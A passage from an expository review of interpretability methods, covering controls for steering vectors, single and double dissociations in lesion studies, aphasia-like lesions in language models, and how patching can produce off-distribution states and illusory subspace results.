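| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

Directions nearly perpendicular to the steering vector still had more than a quarter of its full effect, and directions with a cosine of only 0.30 had almost three-quarters of it. This is good evidence that the steering vector works better than most random directions, but not that the effect is specific to this exact direction.

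The effect depended mainly on the sign of the steering vector, so it was not mainly general disruption. Adding the vector changed the score by +4.23, and adding its exact reverse changed it by −3.90. If we split these results as we did for Eftekharizadeh's patches, the part that does not depend on the sign is (4.23 − 3.90)/2 = 0.17, and the part that does is (4.23 + 3.90)/2 = 4.07.

### Steering effects that beat their controls

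*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports more favourable results for the same steering method. The study covers four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and agreeing with users. Raj chose the layer and strength using one set of data, then kept them fixed when measuring the effects on another. This produced 109 distinct interventions, some meant to increase a behaviour and others to reduce it.

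On average, the interventions moved the probability of the behaviour by 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. Raj compared each intervention with 20 random directions of equal length, 20 directions from shuffled labels, and 20 random directions matched to its off-target KL. For the last group, Raj measured the KL on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and accepted a match within 10%. All three groups had average effects near zero.

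However, a near-zero average is a weak comparison. Directions from shuffled labels are about as likely to point away from the target as towards it, so their effects can cancel. The effects of a control that always increases a behaviour can also cancel, because they count as successes for interventions meant to increase the behaviour and failures for those meant to reduce it. The share of interventions whose effects exceed the upper end of their own controls' effects is more informative. The pooled figures below for equal length and equal KL are calculated from Raj's results for each model.

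| Control | Interventions above the control's 97.5th percentile | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 96.3% | 91% to 100% |
| Equal off-target KL | 84.4% | 80% to 91% |
| Shuffled labels | 72.5% | 53% to 96% |

Directions matched on KL were harder to beat than directions matched on length, and directions from shuffled labels were the hardest. Raj matched the KL for 94.7% of the attempted controls, but for only 82% of those in Mistral.

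These results are less at odds with those of Luo and colleagues than they appear. The steering vector in Qwen3-14B had a larger average effect than 316 of its 320 sign-randomised controls, or 98.75% of them. It would have exceeded their 97.5th percentile, but it failed because its researchers had set a stricter threshold. If they had drawn only 20 of those controls, the chance that none would have beaten the steering vector is about 78%:

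$$\left(\frac{316}{320}\right)^{20} \approx 0.78$$

Twenty draws are also too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile well, since it lies between the two largest draws. Raj therefore treats these shares as descriptive, not as tests of statistical significance. They support the claim that the steering vectors usually work better than equally disruptive random directions, but they can't establish this for any one intervention at the 1% level.

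An intervention can be specific in this sense and still do substantial damage. Raj chose the intervention strengths to limit losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At the setting that allowed losses of up to 3 percentage points, accuracy on a separate set of math word problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. This estimate is rough, because each test had only 64 problems and only 14 of the 56 results showed a clear decrease. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, rose by an average of 6.6%.

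### What a pass or a failure supports

Passing a control test supports specificity relative to that control. For example, if a steering vector outperforms random isotropic directions, this supports the claim that it produces more of the intended effect than most equally disruptive perturbations, but it doesn't show what the vector represents.

Luo and colleagues used 64 facts to test whether steering made models more honest or only more likely to oppose the user. For each fact, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. They applied steering vectors in two models and scored the results in two ways. In all four combinations, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model oppose the user regardless of whether the user was correct.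 Comparing the vector with a random direction can't distinguish opposition from honesty, because a random direction represents neither.

Eftekharizadeh's passing result is open to a similar doubt. Switching the cue changed which option the expert recommended, but it also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain. The intervention might therefore have acted on agreement rather than on which option the expert recommended. Separating the two would require a control that holds agreement fixed.

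If an intervention fails to beat its controls, the researcher has not established that its effect is specific. The effect may be general, the control may contain some of the claimed content, or the test may be too weak. Luo and colleagues examined the last possibility by constructing directions with a known alignment to the gradient of the behaviour score. Directions with an alignment of 0.15 raised the score by an average of 3.94 but did not reliably beat the 95th percentile of all three control families, while those with an alignment of 0.20 did. The original steering vector had an alignment of 0.154, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of that kind.

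A claim that an effect is *not* specific needs its own evidence. For example, Huang's larger experiment on GPT-2 small does not show that the selected heads matter equally for copying and arithmetic. Showing this would require an equivalence test on the difference between the two losses.

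## Comparing damage across tasks: single and double dissociations

In DistilGPT2, ablating the heads that Huang selected damaged copying much more than arithmetic. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, would call this a single dissociation, in which a lesion (damage to one part of the system) impairs task A and spares task B. If another lesion impairs B and spares A, the two results form a double dissociation.

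The best-known example comes from aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but understand fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense and understand poorly. The two disorders typically follow damage to different parts of the brain.

### What the reverse pattern rules out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lesion 1 lowers accuracy on task A from 95% to 50%, but accuracy on task B only from 95% to 92%. Perhaps A depends on the damaged site and B does not. But both tasks might also draw on one shared resource, with A needing more of it:

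| Shared resource left | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 50% | 92% |
| 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 5% | 45% |

A lesion that leaves 70% of the resource produces the single dissociation, even though both tasks use the site. A difference in measurement can also produce one. If the researcher requires an exact answer for A but offers two options for B, the score for A may fall sooner.

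Now suppose lesion 2 leaves A at 91% and lowers B to 45%. In the table, B falls to 45% only when A has fallen to 5%, so the shared resource can't explain both lesions. Different numbers in the table wouldn't help, as long as having more of the resource never makes either task worse. Lesion 1 leaves A worse than lesion 2 does, so it must have left less of the resource. But it also leaves B better, so it must have left more. If $A_1$ is the accuracy on A after lesion 1, and so on, the pattern that rules out a single resource is

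$$A_1 < A_2 \quad \text{and} \quad B_1 > B_2$$

Each inequality compares two scores on the same task. Making a test stricter or more lenient may change the gap between those scores but not which one is higher, so a more sensitive measure can't explain the pattern either.

Comparing the tasks within each lesion is not enough to establish a double dissociation. Suppose lesion 2 had left A at 40% and B at 30%. Lesion 1 would then have hurt A more than B, and lesion 2 would have hurt B more than A. But lesion 2 would have hurt both tasks more than lesion 1 did, so it might just have removed more of a resource they share.

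Neuropsychologists usually have to compare different patients, whose abilities before the injury are often unknown. Researchers who work with neural networks have an advantage because they can make both lesions in identical copies of one model and repeat them as often as they like.

### Double dissociations without separate modules

David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) argues that a double dissociation does not establish that each task has its own module, a self-contained component that does nothing else. Plaut used a small artificial network that he and Tim Shallice had built, which pronounced written words by way of their meaning. A direct pathway turned the letters into a set of semantic features, and a group of "clean-up" units then corrected errors in those features. Concrete words had many more features than abstract words, which gave the clean-up units more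 information to use, so the network came to rely on those units more for concrete words.

Damage to the direct pathway made the initial features noisy for every word. The clean-up units could often repair the features of concrete words but did less for abstract words, so performance fell more on abstract words. Severe damage to the clean-up units lowered performance more on concrete words, which depended on those repairs. The direct pathway still worked well enough for many abstract words.

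The network therefore showed a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, but both pathways took part in reading both kinds, so it would have been wrong to infer a separate module for each.

Plaut also repeated lesions of the same size in the same place, removing a different random set of connections each time. The results varied enough that a researcher who picked out two striking cases could find a double dissociation between two lesions of the same kind. A study of a language model runs the same risk if it reports only one random lesion, or the most dramatic of several.

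John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in *Connectionist Modelling* (1995) that chance dissociations of this sort are artefacts of small networks, where a few connections can matter a great deal for particular words. In a larger network, the effects of many lost connections tend to average out, and Bullinaria and Chater concluded that only single dissociations should remain unless the network is modular in some way. Their argument is a good reply to the results from repeated lesions, but it is weaker against Plaut's comparison of the two pathways, which did contribute differently to reading.

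Defenders of the method, such as Max Coltheart, reply that a double dissociation is meant as evidence for modules, not proof, and should be weighed against other explanations that fit the data. Plaut's network provides one such explanation. There, the double dissociation correctly indicated that the two kinds of word depended on the two pathways to different degrees, but it didn't reveal what either pathway did or show that either served only one kind of word.

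### Removing language-selective units

People whose brain damage is confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar specialisation in language models. They borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas, comparing responses to 240 sentences with those to 240 strings of non-words. They treated each number in a layer's output as a unit, which gives Llama 3 8B 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. They ranked the units by how reliably each was more active on sentences than on non-words, then ablated the top-ranked ones.

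Across ten models, ablating a selected 0.125% of units (about 164 in a model with 131,000 units) lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. When 1% of units were selected and ablated in this way, several models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, while the same models with random ablations still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

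This compares two lesions on the same kind of task. A dissociation between language and other abilities would require some other ability to survive, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that none does. A model that can't process language fails at any task posed in words, so it would get a sum wrong even if it could still add.

They also looked for units specialised for mathematical reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Ablating the top 1% produced the expected pattern in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind.

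Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that the method may have found outlier neurons rather than a language network. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just storing these large values imprecisely can ruin a model. A small random sample would usually miss these neurons, so the random control doesn't test this explanation.

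The ranking offers some protection against selecting units only because their activations are large. It used a t-statistic, which divides the difference in average activation by its uncertainty, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would not change its rank. But a unit with unusually large activations would still rank highly if it consistently responded more to sentences, and ablating it might impair performance on every task. A better test would compare the results with those of ablating control units that have equally large activations.

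Another control is to ablate the least active units, which *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses alongside random ones. This control is weak if the ablation sets activations to zero, because units already near zero barely change.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Three studies from 2026 tried to produce the symptoms of aphasia in language models. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) compared two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo is a dense model, which uses all its neurons on every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 blocks called experts and a router chooses eight of them for each token.

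The researchers trained one copy of each model on transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia and another on transcripts of people with Wernicke's. They ranked neurons or experts by how much each contributed to this training, then damaged the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% by overwriting their weights with random values. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 experts across its 16 layers. As a control, they damaged the same number of randomly chosen units.

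They scored the models on a text version of a clinical test that combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a total out of 100. Larger lesions lowered the score more, and targeted lesions lowered it more than random ones of the same size. In the dense model, the curves for Broca and Wernicke lesions converged at a low score. In the mixture-of-experts model, Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster, and the gap was widest at a lesion size of around 2%.

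Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that language functions are more separate in the mixture-of-experts model. But both curves plot the total score on the same test, so a gap between them is not a double dissociation. The Wernicke experts might matter more for language in general. The convergence in the dense model also doesn't show that the two lesions did the same damage, since one could have impaired comprehension and the other naming and still produced the same total. Separate curves for the four parts of the test would show whether the lesions had opposite effects.

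The units linked to each type of aphasia also mattered for more distinct sets of grammatical rules in the mixture-of-experts model than in the dense model, which is some further evidence of separation. The study's evidence that the lesions produced different symptoms is weaker, because it comes from the models' answers to a single question, "How are you today?"

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to match the errors of 278 stroke patients who had named 175 pictures. They added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images and text, varying the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise. For each patient, they searched 4,000 combinations of these settings for the one that produced the most similar errors. They counted it as a match if the model's count was close enough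 to the patient's for at least six of seven kinds of response, with a tolerance based on how much patients vary when retested.

To see whether the choice of units mattered, they repeated part of the experiment on the units that had responded most strongly during picture naming. These selected units matched 58.3% of patients, and random subsets of the same size matched 59.4%. Selection gave no advantage, but the comparison was not very demanding. The settings affected between 10% and 100% of the units in a layer, and at 80%, a random subset would include about 80% of the selected units. The comparison also covered only the overall share of patients matched, so selected and random units might have produced different errors in individual cases.

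Accuracy did depend on the choice of layer. Averaged over the other settings, the model named 20.2% of pictures correctly with noise in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last. Different layers also produced different mixtures of errors, but the study used only one task, so it can't show a dissociation between tasks. Yang and colleagues stress that a model that makes the same errors as a patient doesn't necessarily make them through the same mechanism. They also describe a study by Roll and colleagues (2026), who lesioned five text-only models and found symptoms largely unlike those of human aphasia.

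### Testing lesions on new prompts

The October study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), searched for attention heads whose removal would make a model sound like a person with aphasia. It trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia and machine-generated nonsense. The models either told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. For each model, the search ranked heads by how aphasic the answer became without them, removed more and more heads until the classifier labelled the answer as the target type, then restored any whose removal was not needed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target type.

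When the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions answered other prompts, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in only one of 184 answers. Models with lesions still performed worse, answering a median of four out of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition correctly, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. These results suggest that the search had found heads that matter for language generally, in combinations that happened to produce the intended type of aphasia on the Cinderella prompt. A researcher who had looked only at the Cinderella stories might have concluded instead that the search had found separate mechanisms for grammar and meaning.

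The Broca and Wernicke lesions also shared many heads. For the same model and task, the median overlap was 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total number of shared heads was three times what chance would produce. When removing a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. Part of this may come from the classifier. Its probabilities add up to 1, so an ablation that lowers the probability of healthy speech will tend to raise the probabilities of several disorders at once.

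The same study had more success with steering vectors, which it computed by subtracting average activations on healthy people's transcripts from those on patients' transcripts. Two experts judged seven models' answers to six prompts that had not been used to choose the layer or strength. In the table, an answer counts if either expert gave it the label.

| Steered towards | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
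|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 (58%) | 9 of 76 (12%) |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 (17%) | 44 of 77 (57%) |

Each vector produced more of its own symptoms and fewer of the other's, so neither was simply a stronger version of the other. The lesions did not show this reversal on new prompts.

Yet the vectors were very similar, with median cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.90. At a similarity of 0.85, the component of one vector perpendicular to the other still has 53% of the first vector's length, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.85^2} \approx 0.53$. A double dissociation can therefore come from interventions that point in similar directions. It also doesn't show that the model normally uses either direction to produce grammar or meaning.

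### What overlapping damage means

If a lesion impairs both subject-verb agreement ("the keys are") and determiner-noun agreement ("these books"), there are at least three possible explanations. The lesioned site may perform one operation that both tasks need, such as working out whether a phrase is plural. It may perform two separate operations, one for each task. Or both tasks may be so fragile that almost any damage of this size would impair them.

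*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports overlap of this kind. In seven models, ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon reduced accuracy by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. This difference makes general fragility a less likely explanation, at least fragility to random damage, but the shared units could still perform one operation or several.

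A further intervention can help to distinguish the three explanations:

| Explanation | Further intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One shared operation | Patch the site from a run on one task into a run on the other | The second task's answer changes to fit the first task's input |
| Separate operations at one site | Ablate smaller parts of the site, or single directions | Some parts damage only one task, and others only the other |
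| General fragility | Make equally disruptive lesions elsewhere | The same two tasks suffer about as much |

To test for a shared operation, a researcher could record the site's activations on "The keys on the cabinet" and insert them while the model completes "She bought this". If the site supplies number to both kinds of agreement, the model should now give "books" a higher probability than "book". The researcher should also repeat the patch with activations from "The key on the cabinet", which should leave "book" more probable. A patch that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce this difference. If neither patch has an effect, the tasks may still share an operation that represents its results differently in each task.

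Smaller lesions have already separated some tasks. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing circuits of individual neurons damaged one task much more selectively than removing circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks. Much of the overlap between the larger circuits may therefore have come from separate operations within the same components. But if two operations use the same neurons, removing neurons one at a time won't separate them, and a researcher would have to look for separate directions.

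To test for general fragility, researchers also need tasks that the lesion should spare. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ablated units linked to theory of mind in 20 models. It predicted damage to theory of mind and to pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, but not to basic linguistic tests. The units were generally involved in pragmatics, and the study concludes that the two abilities share functional units to a non-trivial degree. The shared units could perform one operation or several, so patching between the two kinds of task would be a useful next step.

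Researchers can also measure overlap without lesions, by finding a circuit for each task and counting the connections they share. Hanna and colleagues did this for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks tested the form of language, such as agreement, and half tested its use, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of objects. They divided the number of connections in both circuits by the number in either:

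$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks of form, 0.11 between two tasks of use, and 0.11 between a task of form and a task of use. By this measure, the models had no distinct network for linguistic form. But the measure depends on circuit size. The agreement circuit contained an average of 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for recalling the colours of objects contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.71/3.00 = 0.24.

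They then tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They ran the model on the second task, replaced the activations outside the first task's circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the normal performance remained. Circuits for tasks of form or use did better on other tasks of the same type than on tasks of the other type. The few connections that related circuits share may account for much of this performance, so a small overlap doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

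## When the method of intervention creates damage or hides it

A lesion can impair two tasks because the tasks share a mechanism, or because the lesion gives later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. In the second case, the damage is poor evidence about what the lesioned site does. Interventions can also have problems that don't show in the output. A patch can produce the expected answer through a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, and later components can compensate for an ablation before its effect reaches the output.

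### Damage from off-distribution activations

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 5), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The input *a* depends on the country in the prompt and ranges from 1 to 3. The input *b* comes from an attention head and lies between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt, so the neuron's output is close to *a*. Later layers use this output to name the country.

If a researcher zeroes the head, the sum becomes *a* − 5, which is negative for every country. The neuron then outputs 0 on all prompts and the model can't name any country, although the head carried almost no information about countries. If she instead sets the head's output *b* to its average of 5, the neuron's output changes by at most 0.1. The damage came from the value zero, which the head never produces. This damage shows that the neuron depends on the head's usual output, but it isn't evidence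 against a claim that the country comes from somewhere else.

Repeating the ablation with other replacement values helps distinguish damage caused by losing information from damage caused by the replacement value itself. An average is usually less disruptive than zero, but it can also be off-distribution. For example, a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 10 might average 5, a value it never takes. Damage that persists with zeros, averages and values from many other prompts is more likely to reflect a loss of information.

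Random noise is hard to keep within the natural range. Suppose that activations at a site have 4,096 dimensions but vary almost entirely along 100 directions. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, about 98% of its squared length lies outside those 100 directions, where the input to later layers normally hardly varies.

Strong steering can also push activations outside their natural range, even along a direction that the model uses. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. A researcher can vary the steering strength and mark where the natural range ends. If activations along a direction lie between −2 and 2 on ordinary prompts, and a behaviour changes only when she pushes them to 12, the result is weak evidence about how the model normally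 produces that behaviour.

### Sudden silencing and lasting lesions

Hu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Otchy and colleagues in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted zebra finches' singing. After a permanent lesion to the same region, the birds' singing recovered, so the region can't be indispensable for song.

The bird may recover because the downstream circuits did the same work all along and only needed time to adjust to the missing input, or because other circuits took over work that the region used to do. We therefore can't conclude from the sudden damage that the region produces song, or from the recovery that an intact bird sings without using it.

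An ablation in a neural network is always sudden because the later layers were trained while the site was working, and their weights stay fixed during the experiment. To imitate a lasting lesion, a researcher could keep the site ablated and briefly train the rest of the model on ordinary text with no examples of the damaged task. If the ability returned, the later layers had probably needed only to adjust. If it returned only after many examples of the task itself, the model might have relearned the task, and the site could still have performed it before the ablation.

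### Several mechanisms at one site

Even when wide damage comes from a real loss of information, it may not refute a claim about a narrower mechanism. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that much research has found neurons to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model represents a city's country along the direction *u* = (0.8, 0.6) and its language along the perpendicular direction *w* = (−0.6, 0.8), using the same two neurons. For a city with a country value of 2 and a language value of 1, the activations are

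$$2u + w = (1.6 - 0.6,\ 1.2 + 0.8) = (1, 2)$$

Zeroing the first neuron leaves (0, 2). The country value is now 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the language value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so both have changed. Zeroing the second neuron also changes both values. The damage shows that neither neuron serves only the country, even though the model represents the two properties separately.

A patch along *u* would reveal this. If the source city has a country value of −2, the patched activations are −2*u* + *w* = (−2.2, −0.4), and the language value is still 1. If the model's answer about the country switches while its answer about the language stays the same, the damage from the ablation came from removing two things at once.

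The separation may be less clean in a real model. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and then their directions can't all be perpendicular. If the cosine similarity between *u* and *w* were 0.3, the same patch would move the country value by 4 and the projection onto *w* by 1.2. The patch could then still do some damage to the language, even though the researcher had found the right direction.

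### How patches leave the natural range

Patching can put a model in an unnatural state even though the patched values come from a real run. Suppose a model's activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). A patch that combines the first number from the first run with the second number from the second gives (1, 1). This combination never occurs naturally for that class, because it is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

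Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex sets of natural states, only boxes aligned with the axes contain every state produced by patching between two members. For any other convex set, some patch produces a state outside the set, which they call divergent.

Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud of points into another. They compared natural activations with those after an intervention, and used the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. They tested three methods: adding a difference of averages, replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and patching a subspace found by DAS. All three produced distances above the baseline. They stress that this result alone doesn't invalidate the methods or the claims based on them.

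Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, and a change *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the change has no effect on the product, however unnatural *h* + *v* may be. A change is also harmless to behaviour if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative and the patch keeps its sign. But harm depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know what each entry of *W* contributes to the sum can't ignore *v*, because the individual products change even though their total doesn't.

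Harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive in natural states but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues build a small network with three hidden units, which chooses class A if their activations sum to more than zero and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. Adding the difference between the class averages to each class B state makes the network choose A both times.

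| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first patched state, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. A researcher who looked only at the output would count this as a success but learn nothing about how the network recognises class A.

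The same unit can cause damage that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, whose score is the activation of unit 3 plus a number supplied by the context. The first patched state still gives A when that number is 0.5, but at 0.9 the patched network outputs C, which it would never do in that context without the patch. They call this a dormant behavioural change. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend reporting the divergence and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

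### Keeping interventions close to natural states

One proposed check moves the patched state to the nearest point among the natural states of the intended class, or on the lines between them, and tests whether the effect survives. In the small network, unit 3 then becomes inactive and the network no longer chooses A. However, both patched states move to the same point, where the sum of the units is 0, so the check also removes the effect in the second state, where the patch never activated unit 3. Losing the effect is therefore a reason to suspect a hidden pathway, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

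Grant and colleagues' remedy changes how DAS learns a subspace. Suppose a patch should produce a state with Tokyo's country and Paris's language. They average natural states that have this combination and train DAS with a penalty for patched states far from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of patches that produced the predicted answer.

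They also trained an artificial network on ten classes and compared DAS with a version trained on the penalty alone. The distance along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the success rate stayed above 99%. Subspaces learned with the penalty worked better on a group of classes they had not been trained on. Across these tests, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in success on the new classes.

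Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has limits. It penalises harmless divergence as much as harmful divergence, and a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. It also requires natural examples of the intended combination, which may not exist if one property determines the other.

### Distance is a poor warning

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural states can identify the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the test set, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off and repeated the intervention to determine whether a successful patch had depended on them.

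The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". Liu and Chen scored each warning measure by how often it was higher for a misleading success, which depended on a planted pathway, than for a real one, which didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Two measures of distance at the patched site scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on agreement. On the pronoun task, the misleading successes were often closer to natural states than the real ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

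This limits what a researcher can conclude from comparing distances. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on Gemma 3 moved activations about as far from their original values at one token position as at the next, but changed the model's stated confidence specifically at the first. The size of the shift alone therefore can't explain the effect. But the interventions might still have activated a hidden pathway at one position and not at the other.

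Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They recorded the range of each later neuron on natural runs that gave the same answer as the patched run. They then repeated the patched run while forcing each neuron to stay within its range, and measured how much of the decision disappeared:

$$\text{hidden-pathway contribution} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(L)\,(L - L_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{typical natural } |L|}$$

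Here *L* is the logit difference after the patch, and $L_{\text{clamped}}$ is the logit difference when the neurons are also held in their normal range. If the patch gives a logit difference of 4, the clamped run gives 1, and a typical natural run gives 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. A score of 1 means that unusual activity adds as much to the patched logit difference as the whole mechanism produces in a natural run.

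When planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, this measure scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the same comparison. It often failed when a pathway kept every neuron within its range and only the combination was unnatural, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that first moved later activations towards nearby natural ones did better in most cases but still scored at chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

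### The subspace patching illusion

A hidden pathway can make a patch along a single direction look like the discovery of a variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so it is dormant. Only the third copies the input to the output.

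Now take a base run with input 1 and a source run with input 5, and consider the plane of the first two units. The base state is (1, 0) and the source state is (5, 0). A patch along the sum of the two directions uses *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The components along *v* are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds

$$\frac{5-1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2)$$

and the patched state is (3, 2). The second unit is now active, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the source run's output.

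| What the patch replaces | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $h_1$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The component along *v* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The difference between the inputs comes from $h_1$, and the influence on the output comes from $h_2$. Patching either unit alone has no effect, and neither does patching both completely. Researchers can therefore check a direction by patching its parts separately and then patching the whole site that contains it. It is a warning sign if a narrow patch works but the full patch fails, although the full patch may also fail because one part of it interferes with another.

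This combination can arise in many ways in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity can't affect the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. The model uses the position of the repeated name to choose. They used DAS to find one direction for this position in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later computation can't read. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that three name-copying heads can't read.

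The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. At 100%, the two names would have equal logits on average, and a negative value means that the patch increased the difference in favor of the right name.

| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
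| The unread part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP results fit the illusion. Removing a part of the patch that can't influence the output eliminated most of the patch's effect, and replacing the whole vector had the opposite effect from the patch. The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the copying heads' attention was 0.78, and the heads known to supply the position information write to it.

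The MLP patch also changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Makelov and colleagues reply that removing nearly half the logit difference is a large effect for one component, and that three such components together would change the answer. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a patch in the MLP can succeed without a mechanism that the model has learned.

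They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction in an MLP could change the answer about a landmark's city, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also showed that such patches are approximately equivalent to ROME's weight edits. This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, because an edit can create a new route through a layer that doesn't store the old fact.

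### The reply and later evidence

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, raise two main objections. First, they argue that the technical definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Second, they argue that the illusions in real models are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches.

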